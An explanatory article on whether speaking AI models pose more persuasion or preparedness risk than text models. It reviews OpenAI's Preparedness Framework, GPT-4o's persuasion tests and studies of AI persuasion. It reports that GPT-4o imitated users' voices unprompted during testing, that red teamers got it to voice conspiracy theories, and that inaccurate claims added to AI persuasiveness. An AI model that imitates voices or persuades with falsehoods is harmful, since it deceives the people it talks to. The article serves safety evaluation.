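# Voice in multimodal language models: does it raise persuasion or preparedness risk?

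## What is a voice model, and what counts as preparedness risk?

A voice model is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation: a person talks, and the system answers aloud. At its centre sits a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write and answer text. Speech adds a modality, meaning a form in which a model takes in or gives out information, alongside text and images. By July 2026 more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). (Dictation only turns speech into typed text, so the number who hold spoken conversations is smaller.)

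Voice models raise two worries. A model might persuade people more effectively by speaking than by writing, and speech might add to the severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, that AI companies test for before they release a model. Both depend on how much of a human voice the model takes in and produces, which differs a good deal between designs.

### Three designs

The oldest design, called a cascaded system, chains three models together. A speech recogniser transcribes what the person said, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reports that it took an average of 2.8 seconds to answer with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

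Only text passes between the parts of a cascade. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) therefore cannot influence the language model. If a user says "I'm fine" through tears, the model receives only the words. In the other direction, GPT-4 could not laugh, sing or express emotion through the synthesiser. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes older pipelines that treated about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of the user's turn, so a pause for thought could set off a reply.

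GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, replaced the chain of separate models with a speech-to-speech model, a single neural network that takes in audio and produces audio directly. It could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds, and in 320 on average, which is close to the gap people leave in conversation. GPT-4o is closed, but open systems show how a language model can handle sound. The most common method, as Lu and colleagues explain, cuts the audio into short frames and turns each frame into a few whole numbers, or tokens, which the model predicts the same way it predicts pieces of words. Moshi, a 2024 model from the laboratory Kyutai, uses 12.5 frames a second and eight tokens per frame, so ten seconds of speech become 1,000 tokens. The first token in each frame mainly encodes what the speaker said, and the other seven encode how it sounded.

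Speech-to-speech models can therefore take in a speaker's tone and produce tone in their replies, but turn-taking stayed crude. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that these systems still relied on a turn detector, a tiny separate model that predicted when the user had finished speaking. The system cut the user off if the prediction came too early and felt sluggish if it came too late.

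Speech models can receive a speaker's tone and still make surprisingly poor use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four speech models with cascades, matching the underlying language model where possible. On recognising emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the best cascade scored 51.8% from the transcript alone. Three open speech models, which had the audio, scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash roughly matched the cascade at 51.9% and did better than it on sarcasm (68.1% against 60.0%).

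Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, examined the internal states of four open models and found that information about tone was mostly still there. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, they could read the correct category (question or statement, happy or sad) from the model's internal state. Yet in seven of the eleven, the model's answers were worse than when the prompt stated the tone in words.

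These were fairly small models, but commercial systems show much the same pattern. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. All four ended calls with crying callers who insisted nothing was wrong, and approved wire transfers that callers had authorised in frightened voices. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a cascade came first on emotion understanding, scoring 3.36 against 3.34 for GPT Realtime 2. The gap is too small to mean much, but judging by architecture alone, the cascade should have scored much lower.

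A skilled human persuader notices hesitation in a listener's voice and adjusts. Speech-to-speech design makes this possible for a machine, but the systems these researchers tested in the first half of 2026 mostly acted on the words. The researchers tested only how models listen, not how expressively they can speak or how that expressiveness affects the person hearing it.

In the newest design, called full-duplex, the model can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, in the newsletter The Batch, compares this to a telephone call and earlier voice modes to a walkie-talkie. OpenAI released its version, GPT-Live, on 8 July 2026. GPT-Live has no separate turn detector in its audio path. The model itself selects many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, so timing is part of both its input and its output. It can also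 murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking.

The idea of full-duplex voice is older than GPT-Live. Google Duplex phoned a hair salon to book an appointment in a 2018 demonstration, and Moshi was full-duplex in 2024. Lu and colleagues also warn that more than a dozen recent systems are described as full-duplex but have substantially different abilities, and that many of them do less in practice than their architecture would allow.

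GPT-Live adds delegation. The voice model hands a hard question to a stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch), keeps the conversation going, and speaks the result when it arrives. People who talk to the system therefore no longer have to use a much weaker model than people who type. The Batch reports that GPT-Live-1, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice mode. On BrowseComp, which tests the search for hard-to-find facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%.

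Delegation also brings back part of the cascade. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) describes a version for developers in which the voice model delegates to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. The text model presumably doesn't receive the speaker's tone unless the voice model puts it into words. In a persuasive conversation, the text model could therefore supply the arguments while the voice model supplies the delivery.

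Plain cascades are still useful. *InteractionBench* (2026) measured how well systems stay grounded over conversations of 22 to 24 turns, for instance by rejecting a false accusation about what they said earlier. GPT-Live passed 44 of 52 probes and a cascade passed 39. But a cascade was the slowest system in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which tested voice agents on tasks that require tools. It took 10.12 seconds, while the fastest system took 4.25.

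### OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI uses "preparedness" to mean its work on the worst things its models might make possible. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, set out how the company would measure and respond to those dangers. The framework covered catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Most of what can go wrong in a voice chat, such as a wrong answer or one lonely user's attachment to a friendly voice, falls well short of this threshold for preparedness risk.

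The framework tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or carry out AI research without human help

OpenAI graded each category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safety measures. It could deploy a model only if every score after safety measures was medium or below, and could develop it further only if every score was high or below. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on that model, explains that the highest category score set the overall score. GPT-4o was rated medium overall because it scored medium on persuasion and low on the other three categories.

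For persuasion, the four levels compare a model's output with what human persuaders can do:

| Level | Persuasion threshold, paraphrased | OpenAI's reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a poor-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little impact |
| Medium | About as persuasive as ordinary human material, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a random stranger | Comparable to hiring a very large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns, marketing or scams |
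| High | As persuasive as a person who can bring about change across a whole country | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The reasoning behind the scale concerns cost as much as skill. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, and a model could make everything up to its own level almost free. OpenAI's two examples of strong persuasion, a one-to-one grassroots conversation and a highly polished podcast, are both spoken, but the thresholds don't distinguish between speech and text. A voice model's rating therefore shows roughly how it compares with human persuaders, but not whether it persuades better than the same model in writing.

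The upper levels are also hard to test. OpenAI describes the high level as a "country-wide change agent", and nobody can put such a person into an experiment as a comparison group. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Its sample tests were more concrete. They would measure whether long conversations with a digital "friend" shift political views more when the friend is a model, whether a model's appeals raise charitable donations, and whether employees run code with a hidden backdoor because ChatGPT supplied it. The sample results used X as a placeholder for the percentages.

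OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence from testing, and its chair sent each case to the company's leadership with suggested next steps. The leadership appointed the group's members in consultation with the board. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, made the final decision and could do so without the group. The board oversaw these decisions and could reverse them.

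OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which a new model scores high on persuasion. The chair of OpenAI's review group accepts the evidence, which blocks release until safety measures lower the score to medium. It also triggers tighter security against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups. The leadership approves the plan, the board lets it stand, and an outside audit confirms the lower score before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the same group reviewed GPT-Live that year and judged that the voice models could not plausibly reach the high level without delegation. By then, however, OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its preparedness framework.

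### Persuasive effect and marginal risk

Researchers usually compare a voice with a text, or with a human, by measuring the persuasive effect, which is the average change in opinion that a message or conversation causes relative to a control group.

Suppose 200 people rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, talk for ten minutes with an AI that argues for the tax. The other half talk with the same AI about cooking. Average support rises from 50 to 57 in the first group. In the cooking group it rises from 50 to 52, perhaps because the tax was in the news that week. The persuasive effect is 7 − 2 = 5 points. Without the cooking group as a control, we would attribute all 7 points to the AI.

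In this example, another hundred people argue about the tax with the same AI by typing. Their support rises from 50 to 56, an effect of 4 points. The speaking AI clearly persuades people, but voice adds only 1 point to the effect of the same AI in writing.

Small differences like this take large studies to detect. If individual changes in opinion vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a true difference of 1 point, it needs about 6,300 in each group. An experiment can easily be large enough to show that a voice model changes people's opinions but far too small to show whether the voice contributed to the change.

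The marginal risk of voice is the risk a model poses with speech beyond what it already poses in text. OpenAI's overall score measures this only coarsely, because speech can make a model that already rates medium for persuasion in text noticeably more persuasive without raising its score.

Voice could add risk by giving the model a capability it lacks in text. The clearest example is imitating a particular person's voice, which is useful for fraud. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and added a classifier that stops the output if it detects any other voice. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

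Speech can also make an existing capability easier to access. A model's spoken arguments may be no better than its typed ones, but they can reach someone who is driving or who answers the phone. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026 with support for phone calls, at $0.05 a minute for the voice layer. At that price, a thousand ten-minute calls cost $500, plus charges for the phone line and the model behind the voice. A model making these calls is an example of the cheap workforce described in the framework's medium level.

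Finally, safeguards that hold in text may be weaker in speech. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's trained refusals mostly carried over to audio. Its tests counted a 0.95 share of responses as safe in text and 0.93 in audio. The web version of OpenAI's system card gives 0.99 and 1.0 instead, but the gap is small in both versions. However, those tests used synthetic speech, and OpenAI also saw anecdotal signs that poor-quality audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable.

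Full-duplex conversation makes safeguarding even harder, because a check has to work while the model is already talking. GPT-Live's monitoring can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. But parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate turns, and Uberti and Malkani describe how a server reconstructs them from overlapping speech. The newest message's wording and named speaker can still change until one speaker has been talking for long enough.

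## What did OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice measure and find?

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, about three months after it announced the model. In the summary, the company writes that GPT-4o's voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". Of the four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, persuasion was the only one it tested in both speech and text. It rated persuasion risk low for voice and medium for text, though the text rating was only just above low.

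The two ratings come from separate experiments, each with its own subject matter and human competitors. The voice experiment compared GPT-4o's speech with human speech, and neither experiment compared GPT-4o's speech with its text. The lower rating for voice therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o persuades less by speaking than by writing.

### Text against professional writers

For the text test, OpenAI used GPT-4o to write articles and run chatbots, and measured how these affected participants' opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. It compared these effects with those of articles by professional human writers, and reported liberal and conservative results separately for each topic.

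Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it beat them in three comparisons out of twelve. (Twelve is presumably three topics times two political sides times two AI formats, the article and the chatbot.)

How impressive this is depends on what OpenAI means by saying the AI "exceeded" the human material. If GPT-4o's average was simply higher in three of the twelve comparisons, it did slightly worse than we would expect from a persuader as good as the professionals, which should win about six. Such a persuader would win three or fewer about 7% of the time, if we treat the comparisons as independent. But if GPT-4o was ahead by a statistically significant margin three times, it almost certainly outdid professional writers in at least one comparison, because at the usual 5% level, chance alone would give an equally good persuader only about 0.3 such wins in twelve.

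Both readings are compatible with a medium rating, the level of an ordinary op-ed. OpenAI pre-registered its thresholds, so it couldn't change them after seeing the results. However, the system card doesn't give their numerical values, so outsiders can't check how narrowly the text crossed into medium.

GPT-4o looked more persuasive in a later test. In its safety report on the o1 models, OpenAI placed GPT-4o at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers, meaning its argument had about an 80–90% chance of being judged more persuasive than a randomly selected human response. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because a randomly selected response is easier to beat than a professional's article, and people can judge an argument persuasive without changing their minds.

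### Speech against human speech

For the voice test, OpenAI changed its method to measure hypothetical party preferences instead of opinions on issues, and to survey people again a week later. It tested GPT-4o's voice in audio clips and in spoken conversations with several turns, and compared each with a human counterpart in the same format.

More than 3,800 people took part, all living in US states where three election forecasters (the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball) agreed that one party was likely or certain to win the Senate race. OpenAI presumably didn't want its experiment to influence a close election.

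The PDF of the system card describes the immediate results mainly as ratios. The web version also gives the effects themselves:

| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect a week later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% | 14% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% | 20% |
| GPT-4o audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% | None |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% | 15% |

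GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the persuasive effect of human conversations (5.74 divided by 8.85), and its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. OpenAI therefore concluded that the voice model was not more persuasive than a human in either format.

A single clip or conversation immediately moved party preference by about 6%, which is not trivial for a subject on which most people already have a view. The low rating, which the framework illustrates with a poor-quality article, seems strange for an effect two thirds to three quarters the size of a human speaker's, but it makes sense if the human partners in the test were ordinary strangers. The framework gives a talk with a random stranger as an example of medium persuasion, and GPT-4o would then have fallen short of it.

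Most of the effect had faded a week later, whether the speaker was an AI or a human, so the fading doesn't show that people discount what a machine tells them once they have had time to think. Participants heard OpenAI's debrief, which included clips supporting the opposite side, only after they had completed the follow-up survey, so the debrief didn't cause the fading.

### How precise are the figures?

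OpenAI's written description of the voice test leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge these numbers:

- how many people were in each group, and how many answered again a week later
- whether there was a control group
- what the percentages measure, for instance points on a rating scale or the share of people who switched party
- how widely individual answers varied, and the confidence intervals around the averages
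- how long the clips and conversations lasted
- who the human speakers were, and whether participants knew when they were talking to an AI
- what instructions GPT-4o received

Without a control group, the ratios would be unreliable. For example, if that week's news caused 2 points of every change, the true effect would be 3.74 points for GPT-4o's conversations and 6.85 for the human ones, making the ratio 55% rather than 65%. The gap would still be 3.11 points.

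Whether the gap could be due to chance depends on the group sizes and on how much individuals vary. OpenAI reported neither, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It treats the percentages as points and assumes that 3,800 people were split into five equal groups of 760, the four in the table and a control group.

The standard error measures the uncertainty in the difference between two group averages. It equals the standard deviation of individual answers multiplied by √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. With 760 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15 × √(2/760), or about 0.8 points. As a rule of thumb, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before we can rule out chance with reasonable confidence.

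| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error | Conversation gap (3.11 points) | Clip gap (1.74 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.77 | 4.0 standard errors | 2.3 standard errors |
| 30 points | 1.54 | 2.0 standard errors | 1.1 standard errors |
| 50 points | 2.56 | 1.2 standard errors | 0.7 standard errors |

A standard deviation of 15 or 30 points would be plausible if people rated the parties on a scale from 0 to 100. It would be about 50 points if they picked one of two parties and split roughly evenly.

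If individuals varied little, GPT-4o was less persuasive than humans in both formats. With a standard deviation of 30 points, only the conversation gap reaches two standard errors, and only barely. With one of 50 points, the test couldn't distinguish GPT-4o from a human. The 65% ratio is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 80% if the standard deviation were 15 points, and from about 35% to 95% if it were 30.

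Unless the test lacked a control group or had very unequal groups, it gives stronger evidence that a speaking AI can shift stated party preferences than that the AI shifts them less than a human does. Even if the standard deviation were 50 points, GPT-4o's conversations would have moved people 2.2 standard errors further than the control group, and its clips 2.4.

The differences between conversations and clips in the table of results could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that conversation helps humans but not GPT-4o. Talking with a human had an effect about 1 point larger than listening to a human clip, while talking with GPT-4o had an effect 0.34 points smaller than listening to its clip. The 0.34-point difference is less than half a standard error even in the most favourable row above.

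It would be surprising if interaction added nothing. In a later text study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's clips may have been longer or better than a 200-word message, and so harder to beat. Or GPT-4o may have responded to people in ways that didn't make it more persuasive. OpenAI's published figures don't show which explanation is right.

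The same text study found that 36 to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month, compared with 14% after a week for GPT-4o's spoken conversations. This contrast is also weaker than it looks, because the estimate for the spoken conversations is imprecise. With a standard deviation of 15 points and no dropouts, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining 0.82-point effect would run from about −0.7 to 2.3 points, and the upper end is 40% of the immediate effect. Some participants probably did drop out, which would make the interval wider. The negative figure for GPT-4o's clips is also too imprecise to be evidence that they backfired.

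### Why "low" for voice and "medium" for text can't be compared

Despite this uncertainty, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human voice in its test. It would need a different experiment to conclude that the voice was less persuasive than GPT-4o's text, because the voice and text tests differed in almost every respect.

| | Text test | Voice test |
|---|---|---|
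| Outcome | Opinions on political issues | Hypothetical party preference |
| AI material | Articles and chatbots | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human comparison | Articles by professionals | Human clips and human conversations |
| Follow-up | None reported | After one week |
| Main result | Not ahead overall, ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | 78% of the human effect for clips, 65% for conversations |
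| Rating | Medium, marginally | Low |

The outcomes may not be equally easy to change. Someone who has never thought much about the minimum wage might change their answer after one good argument, while their party preference may be part of how they see themselves. A spoken message could then be as persuasive as a written one and still show a smaller measured effect. But party preference could also have been easier to change, since the question was hypothetical and participants could change their answers without consequences.

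The human comparisons matter even more, since the framework defines its levels by what human persuaders can do. In the text test, OpenAI compared a chatbot that could answer objections with an article that couldn't. In the voice test, it compared GPT-4o's conversations with those of a live person, who could answer objections just as well. GPT-4o's spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. By the test's own figures, the same conversations would have had 73% of the human effect if OpenAI had compared them with the human clips, which is closer to how it treated the chatbots.

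We also don't know whether the human speakers were as skilled as the professional writers. A trained campaigner would be much harder to beat than another survey participant, so a model's rating could fall from medium to low just because it was compared with more skilled people.

OpenAI reported how much of the voice effect remained at a follow-up one week later, but it reported no such result for text. If the fading contributed to voice's low rating, then OpenAI rated voice partly on a measure it didn't report for text. OpenAI doesn't explain how much the follow-up affected the rating.

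To measure how much risk voice adds, researchers would have to directly compare typing with talking. With 760 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed above, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2 points.

OpenAI may still be right, under its own scoring, that voice doesn't meaningfully increase preparedness risk. Text was already rated medium, so voice would have changed the overall rating only if it had been rated high. The voice persuaded less than the people in the experiment did, so it was clearly far below that level.

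### Can an emotional voice make falsehoods more convincing?

Before the release, OpenAI invited more than 100 outside testers, called red teamers, to look for dangerous behaviour. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Testing ran from early March to late June 2024. The early testers had only single exchanges with unfinished versions of the model. In the last phase, 65 testers held real-time conversations with the model through the iPhone app.

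The red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Earlier GPT models would write such things too, but the testers worried that people might find a falsehood more convincing when they heard it, especially if the user had told the model to speak with emotion or emphasis.

OpenAI replied by pointing to the persuasion tests, in which text scored no higher than medium and speech no higher than low. This reply is somewhat convincing, because if GPT-4o's voice persuades people less than a human voice does, a propagandist can already do better with a human speaker, and the model mainly makes the work cheaper.

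But the persuasion tests didn't measure what worried the red teamers. The voice test measured which party people preferred, and someone could come to believe a false story about a vaccine without changing their party preference. OpenAI also doesn't report whether GPT-4o spoke emotively in the clips and conversations. An average effect measured with a calm, pleasant voice would be weak evidence of how persuasive the same model is when it pleads or sounds alarmed.

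A direct test would present the same false claim to three groups, as text, in a flat voice or in an emotional voice, and then measure how many people in each group believed it. Comparing the flat voice with the text would isolate the effect of hearing the claim, and comparing the two voices would isolate the effect of emotion.

Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI accepts that delivery can matter. It restricted erotic and violent speech because such content "may be more evocative or harmful" aloud than in text. It also warns that a human-like voice could make people trust false statements more than they should. Neither passage includes a measurement to confirm the red teamers' concern, but both suggest that OpenAI found it plausible. The low rating for voice is too indirect to rule it out.

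Existing safeguards weren't well suited to the problem either. OpenAI's moderation system checked written transcripts of what the user and the model said, so it couldn't respond to tone of voice. OpenAI listed misinformation among the risks for which its safeguards were still at an early stage or in development, and relied partly on usage policies that forbid intentionally misleading people.

### What can the test still tell us?

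OpenAI retired the GPT-4o text model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT's voice feature continued on a different model with a similar base, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, until OpenAI made GPT-Live the default in July.

OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining text versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and the audio versions on 20 January. The speech versions that developers received in October 2024, soon after the persuasion test, have been unavailable since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Outsiders who wanted to repeat the voice test would have to use a later version and guess at the clips, instructions and survey questions.

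The test is still useful evidence of what a speech-to-speech model could do in 2024. GPT-4o's voice could shift stated party preferences in a single sitting, and developers can presumably still build a model that does this. The test is much weaker evidence of how persuasive voice models can become. GPT-4o produced both its arguments and its speech, while GPT-Live can take its arguments from a stronger text model, so even a perfectly precise result for GPT-4o wouldn't apply to GPT-Live.

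The human results are less dated than the AI ones, because people presumably haven't become much more or less persuasive since 2024. If OpenAI still has the materials, it could run the same experiment on a new voice model and compare it with the old human baseline. To match the human conversations, the new model would need an effect 54% larger than GPT-4o's, or about 3 points more. In the text study by Hackenburg and colleagues, The Decoder reports, ten times as much computing power raised persuasion by only 1.59 points, but special training after the main training run made a much larger difference. If these text results carry over to speech, which they may not, a developer who deliberately trained a voice model to persuade might make up the 3-point difference without a much bigger model.

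## Why might an AI persuade less by speaking than by writing?

In text, AI models persuade people largely by giving them a lot of information quickly. Most people read faster than people normally talk, so a model that speaks may get through fewer arguments in the same time. Listeners also can't skim or reread, which matters most when the argument is hard to follow.

### What happened when researchers slowed an AI down

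The best evidence on throughput comes from typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

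The AI beat every group of humans. It led ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6, although the debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight paid hours researching the issues.

For the second experiment, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters and let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI still won by 4.1 points. The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to the debaters' pace, with a target of 51 words per reply and 92 seconds per response. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limited version's lead over the debaters who had practised was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

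Comparing the two versions of the AI is more useful for understanding voice, because only their delivery differed. The constrained version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the other.

It also made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so inaccurate claims apparently also help persuade people.

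Thirteen averages can't prove that the claims themselves did the persuading, but an earlier and larger text study supports that explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned models to different persuasion strategies in conversations with 76,977 people. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (listening and exchanging personal experiences) were both less persuasive than the simple instruction.

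In that study, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. This is a lot for one factor, but it leaves more than half unexplained.

### How much information fits into speech?

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and silently read English at about 240. The constrained AI delivered 55 words every 92 seconds in practice, or about 36 words a minute. The time each method needs for one of the unconstrained AI's 294-word replies is therefore very different:

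| Delivery | Words per minute | Time for 294 words |
|---|---|---|
| Text, read at an average pace | 240 | 1 min 14 s |
| Speech | 150 | 1 min 58 s |
| Constrained AI | 36 | About 8 min |

Speech is much closer in throughput to ordinary text than to the constrained AI's output. If only throughput mattered, the AI should lose less by speaking than the 4.2 points it lost in the experiment.

We can make a rough estimate of how much less. Suppose a spoken conversation lasts as long as a typed one, and the AI's side takes up the same share of the time. At 150 words a minute instead of 240, the AI would deliver 63% as many words, and about 23 claims instead of 37. Suppose also that each halving of the number of claims costs the same number of points, which fits the straight line that Hackenburg and colleagues drew through their results on a logarithmic scale. A drop from 37 claims to 12 cost 4.2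 points, so a drop from 37 to 23 would cost

4.2 × ln(37/23) ÷ ln(37/12) ≈ 1.8 points.

The AI's total effect was 13.9 points, so speech would reduce it by about an eighth. An experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, if individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 15 points.

This is an inference from text, since nobody in these experiments spoke, and it may overstate how much persuasiveness an AI would lose by speaking. The constrained AI wrote shorter replies, and people waited a minute and a half for each one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of delay. If the delay caused some of the loss, perhaps because people got bored or forgot what had been said, a voice model that answers in a fraction of a second would avoid that part.

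Hackenburg and colleagues caution that spoken and face-to-face conversations differ from text in many ways besides speed, and that humans might be more or less persuasive in them than in text. They also cite large studies that found only a small advantage for political video over text, and no benefit from adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations.

Speech would probably reduce an AI's lead over humans more than it would reduce the AI's own persuasiveness. The AI could lose that lead even if it persuaded nearly as well aloud as in writing, because people speak much faster than they type. The debaters typed 54 words in about 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute. By speaking, they could deliver more than four times as much, while the AI would deliver somewhat less than it does in text, so most of its advantage in words per minute would disappear. This may partly explain why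 GPT-4o's spoken conversations had only 65% of the effect of human ones in OpenAI's 2024 test, although GPT-4o was also a weaker model than most of those in the 2026 experiments.

### Why would the number of claims matter?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. The explanations have different implications for speech.

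- Each claim might add a little persuasion of its own. A speaking AI would then lose something for every claim it had no time to make.
- A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. A reader can skim until they find it, whereas a listener has to wait for it. But a listener can also interrupt and say what they actually care about, which would help the AI choose.
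- People might treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A reader sees a long reply at a glance. A listener can't see how much is coming, and may find a long speech tedious rather than impressive.

The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages give people less opportunity to think of objections. Speech might limit objections as well as text does, or better, because a listener who stops to think of one misses the next sentence.

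All of this concerns opinions, and getting people to act may depend less on the amount of information. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In their fourth experiment, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to describe concretely what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. It raised donations by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional fundraisers. A model may not need 37 claims to do this, so speaking instead of writing could weaken an appeal for money less than it weakens an argument about tax policy.

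### Hard arguments are harder to follow by ear

A listener has to remember the earlier steps of an argument while hearing new ones, whereas a reader can slow down at a difficult sentence, go back to an earlier one, or look ahead.

People understand simple material about as well by listening as by reading. Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found no reliable overall difference in comprehension between the two. Reading was slightly better, by 0.13 standard deviations, when people could set their own pace. The gap was larger, at 0.36 standard deviations, on questions that required inference, and it disappeared on questions about what the text literally said.

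The length of an explanation also affects how well people learn from speech. In *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information*, Leahy and Sweller taught people to interpret a contour map. When the explanations were long, people learned less from spoken text than from the same text in writing. When the researchers made the explanations short enough, people learned more from speech combined with the visual material than from the visual material alone.

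Persuasive arguments about policy are often long and require inferences. In 1976, the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly published the classic experiment on how this affects persuasion. Chaiken's master's thesis, *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change* (1975), which Eagly supervised, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

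Chaiken gave 252 students a case about a company that had stopped paying its unionised workers a Christmas bonus. They then received a message of about 955 words defending the company, as a transcript, an audio recording or a video. Each medium had an easy and a hard version with essentially the same content. The easy version averaged about 20 words per sentence. The hard one averaged about 30 and used rarer words, such as "wage accretion" instead of "wage increase".

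The students then gave their opinion on a 15-point scale. The table shows how far they moved towards the company's side, compared with a control group of 47 students who read only the background to the case:

| Medium | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 2.94 | 4.73 |
| Audio | 3.75 | 2.32 |
| Video | 4.78 | 3.02 |

With the hard version, the written message was about twice as persuasive as the recording, a difference significant at the 1% level. With the easy version, the recording scored 0.81 points higher, which was not significant at that level.

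Everyone received the same arguments in the same seven minutes, so this result can't be due to one group receiving more arguments. But at 240 words a minute, readers needed only about four minutes to finish the text, leaving about three for rereading.

The students' memory fits this explanation. Readers recalled an average of 2.37 of the message's arguments, compared with 1.98 for listeners, and the readers' advantage in comprehension came mostly from the hard version. Students also disliked listening to the hard version. In the audio and video groups, Chaiken could no longer detect an effect of difficulty on opinion after adjusting for both how much people remembered and how pleasant they found the experience. Annoyance may therefore account for part of the lost persuasion that we would otherwise attribute to confusion.

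Why does the ranking of the media change with difficulty? Chaiken relied on a model by the psychologist William McGuire, in which a message changes someone's mind only if the person takes it in and then accepts it. The probability of persuasion is the product of the two:

P(persuaded) = P(takes it in) × P(accepts it, having taken it in).

As an invented example, suppose people accept 50% of what they take in by ear and 40% of what they take in by reading, perhaps because of vocal cues such as a confident tone. If everyone takes in 90% of an easy message, listeners accept more of the message than readers do, 45% compared with 36%. If readers take in 80% of a hard message and listeners only 50%, readers accept more of it, 32% compared with 25%.

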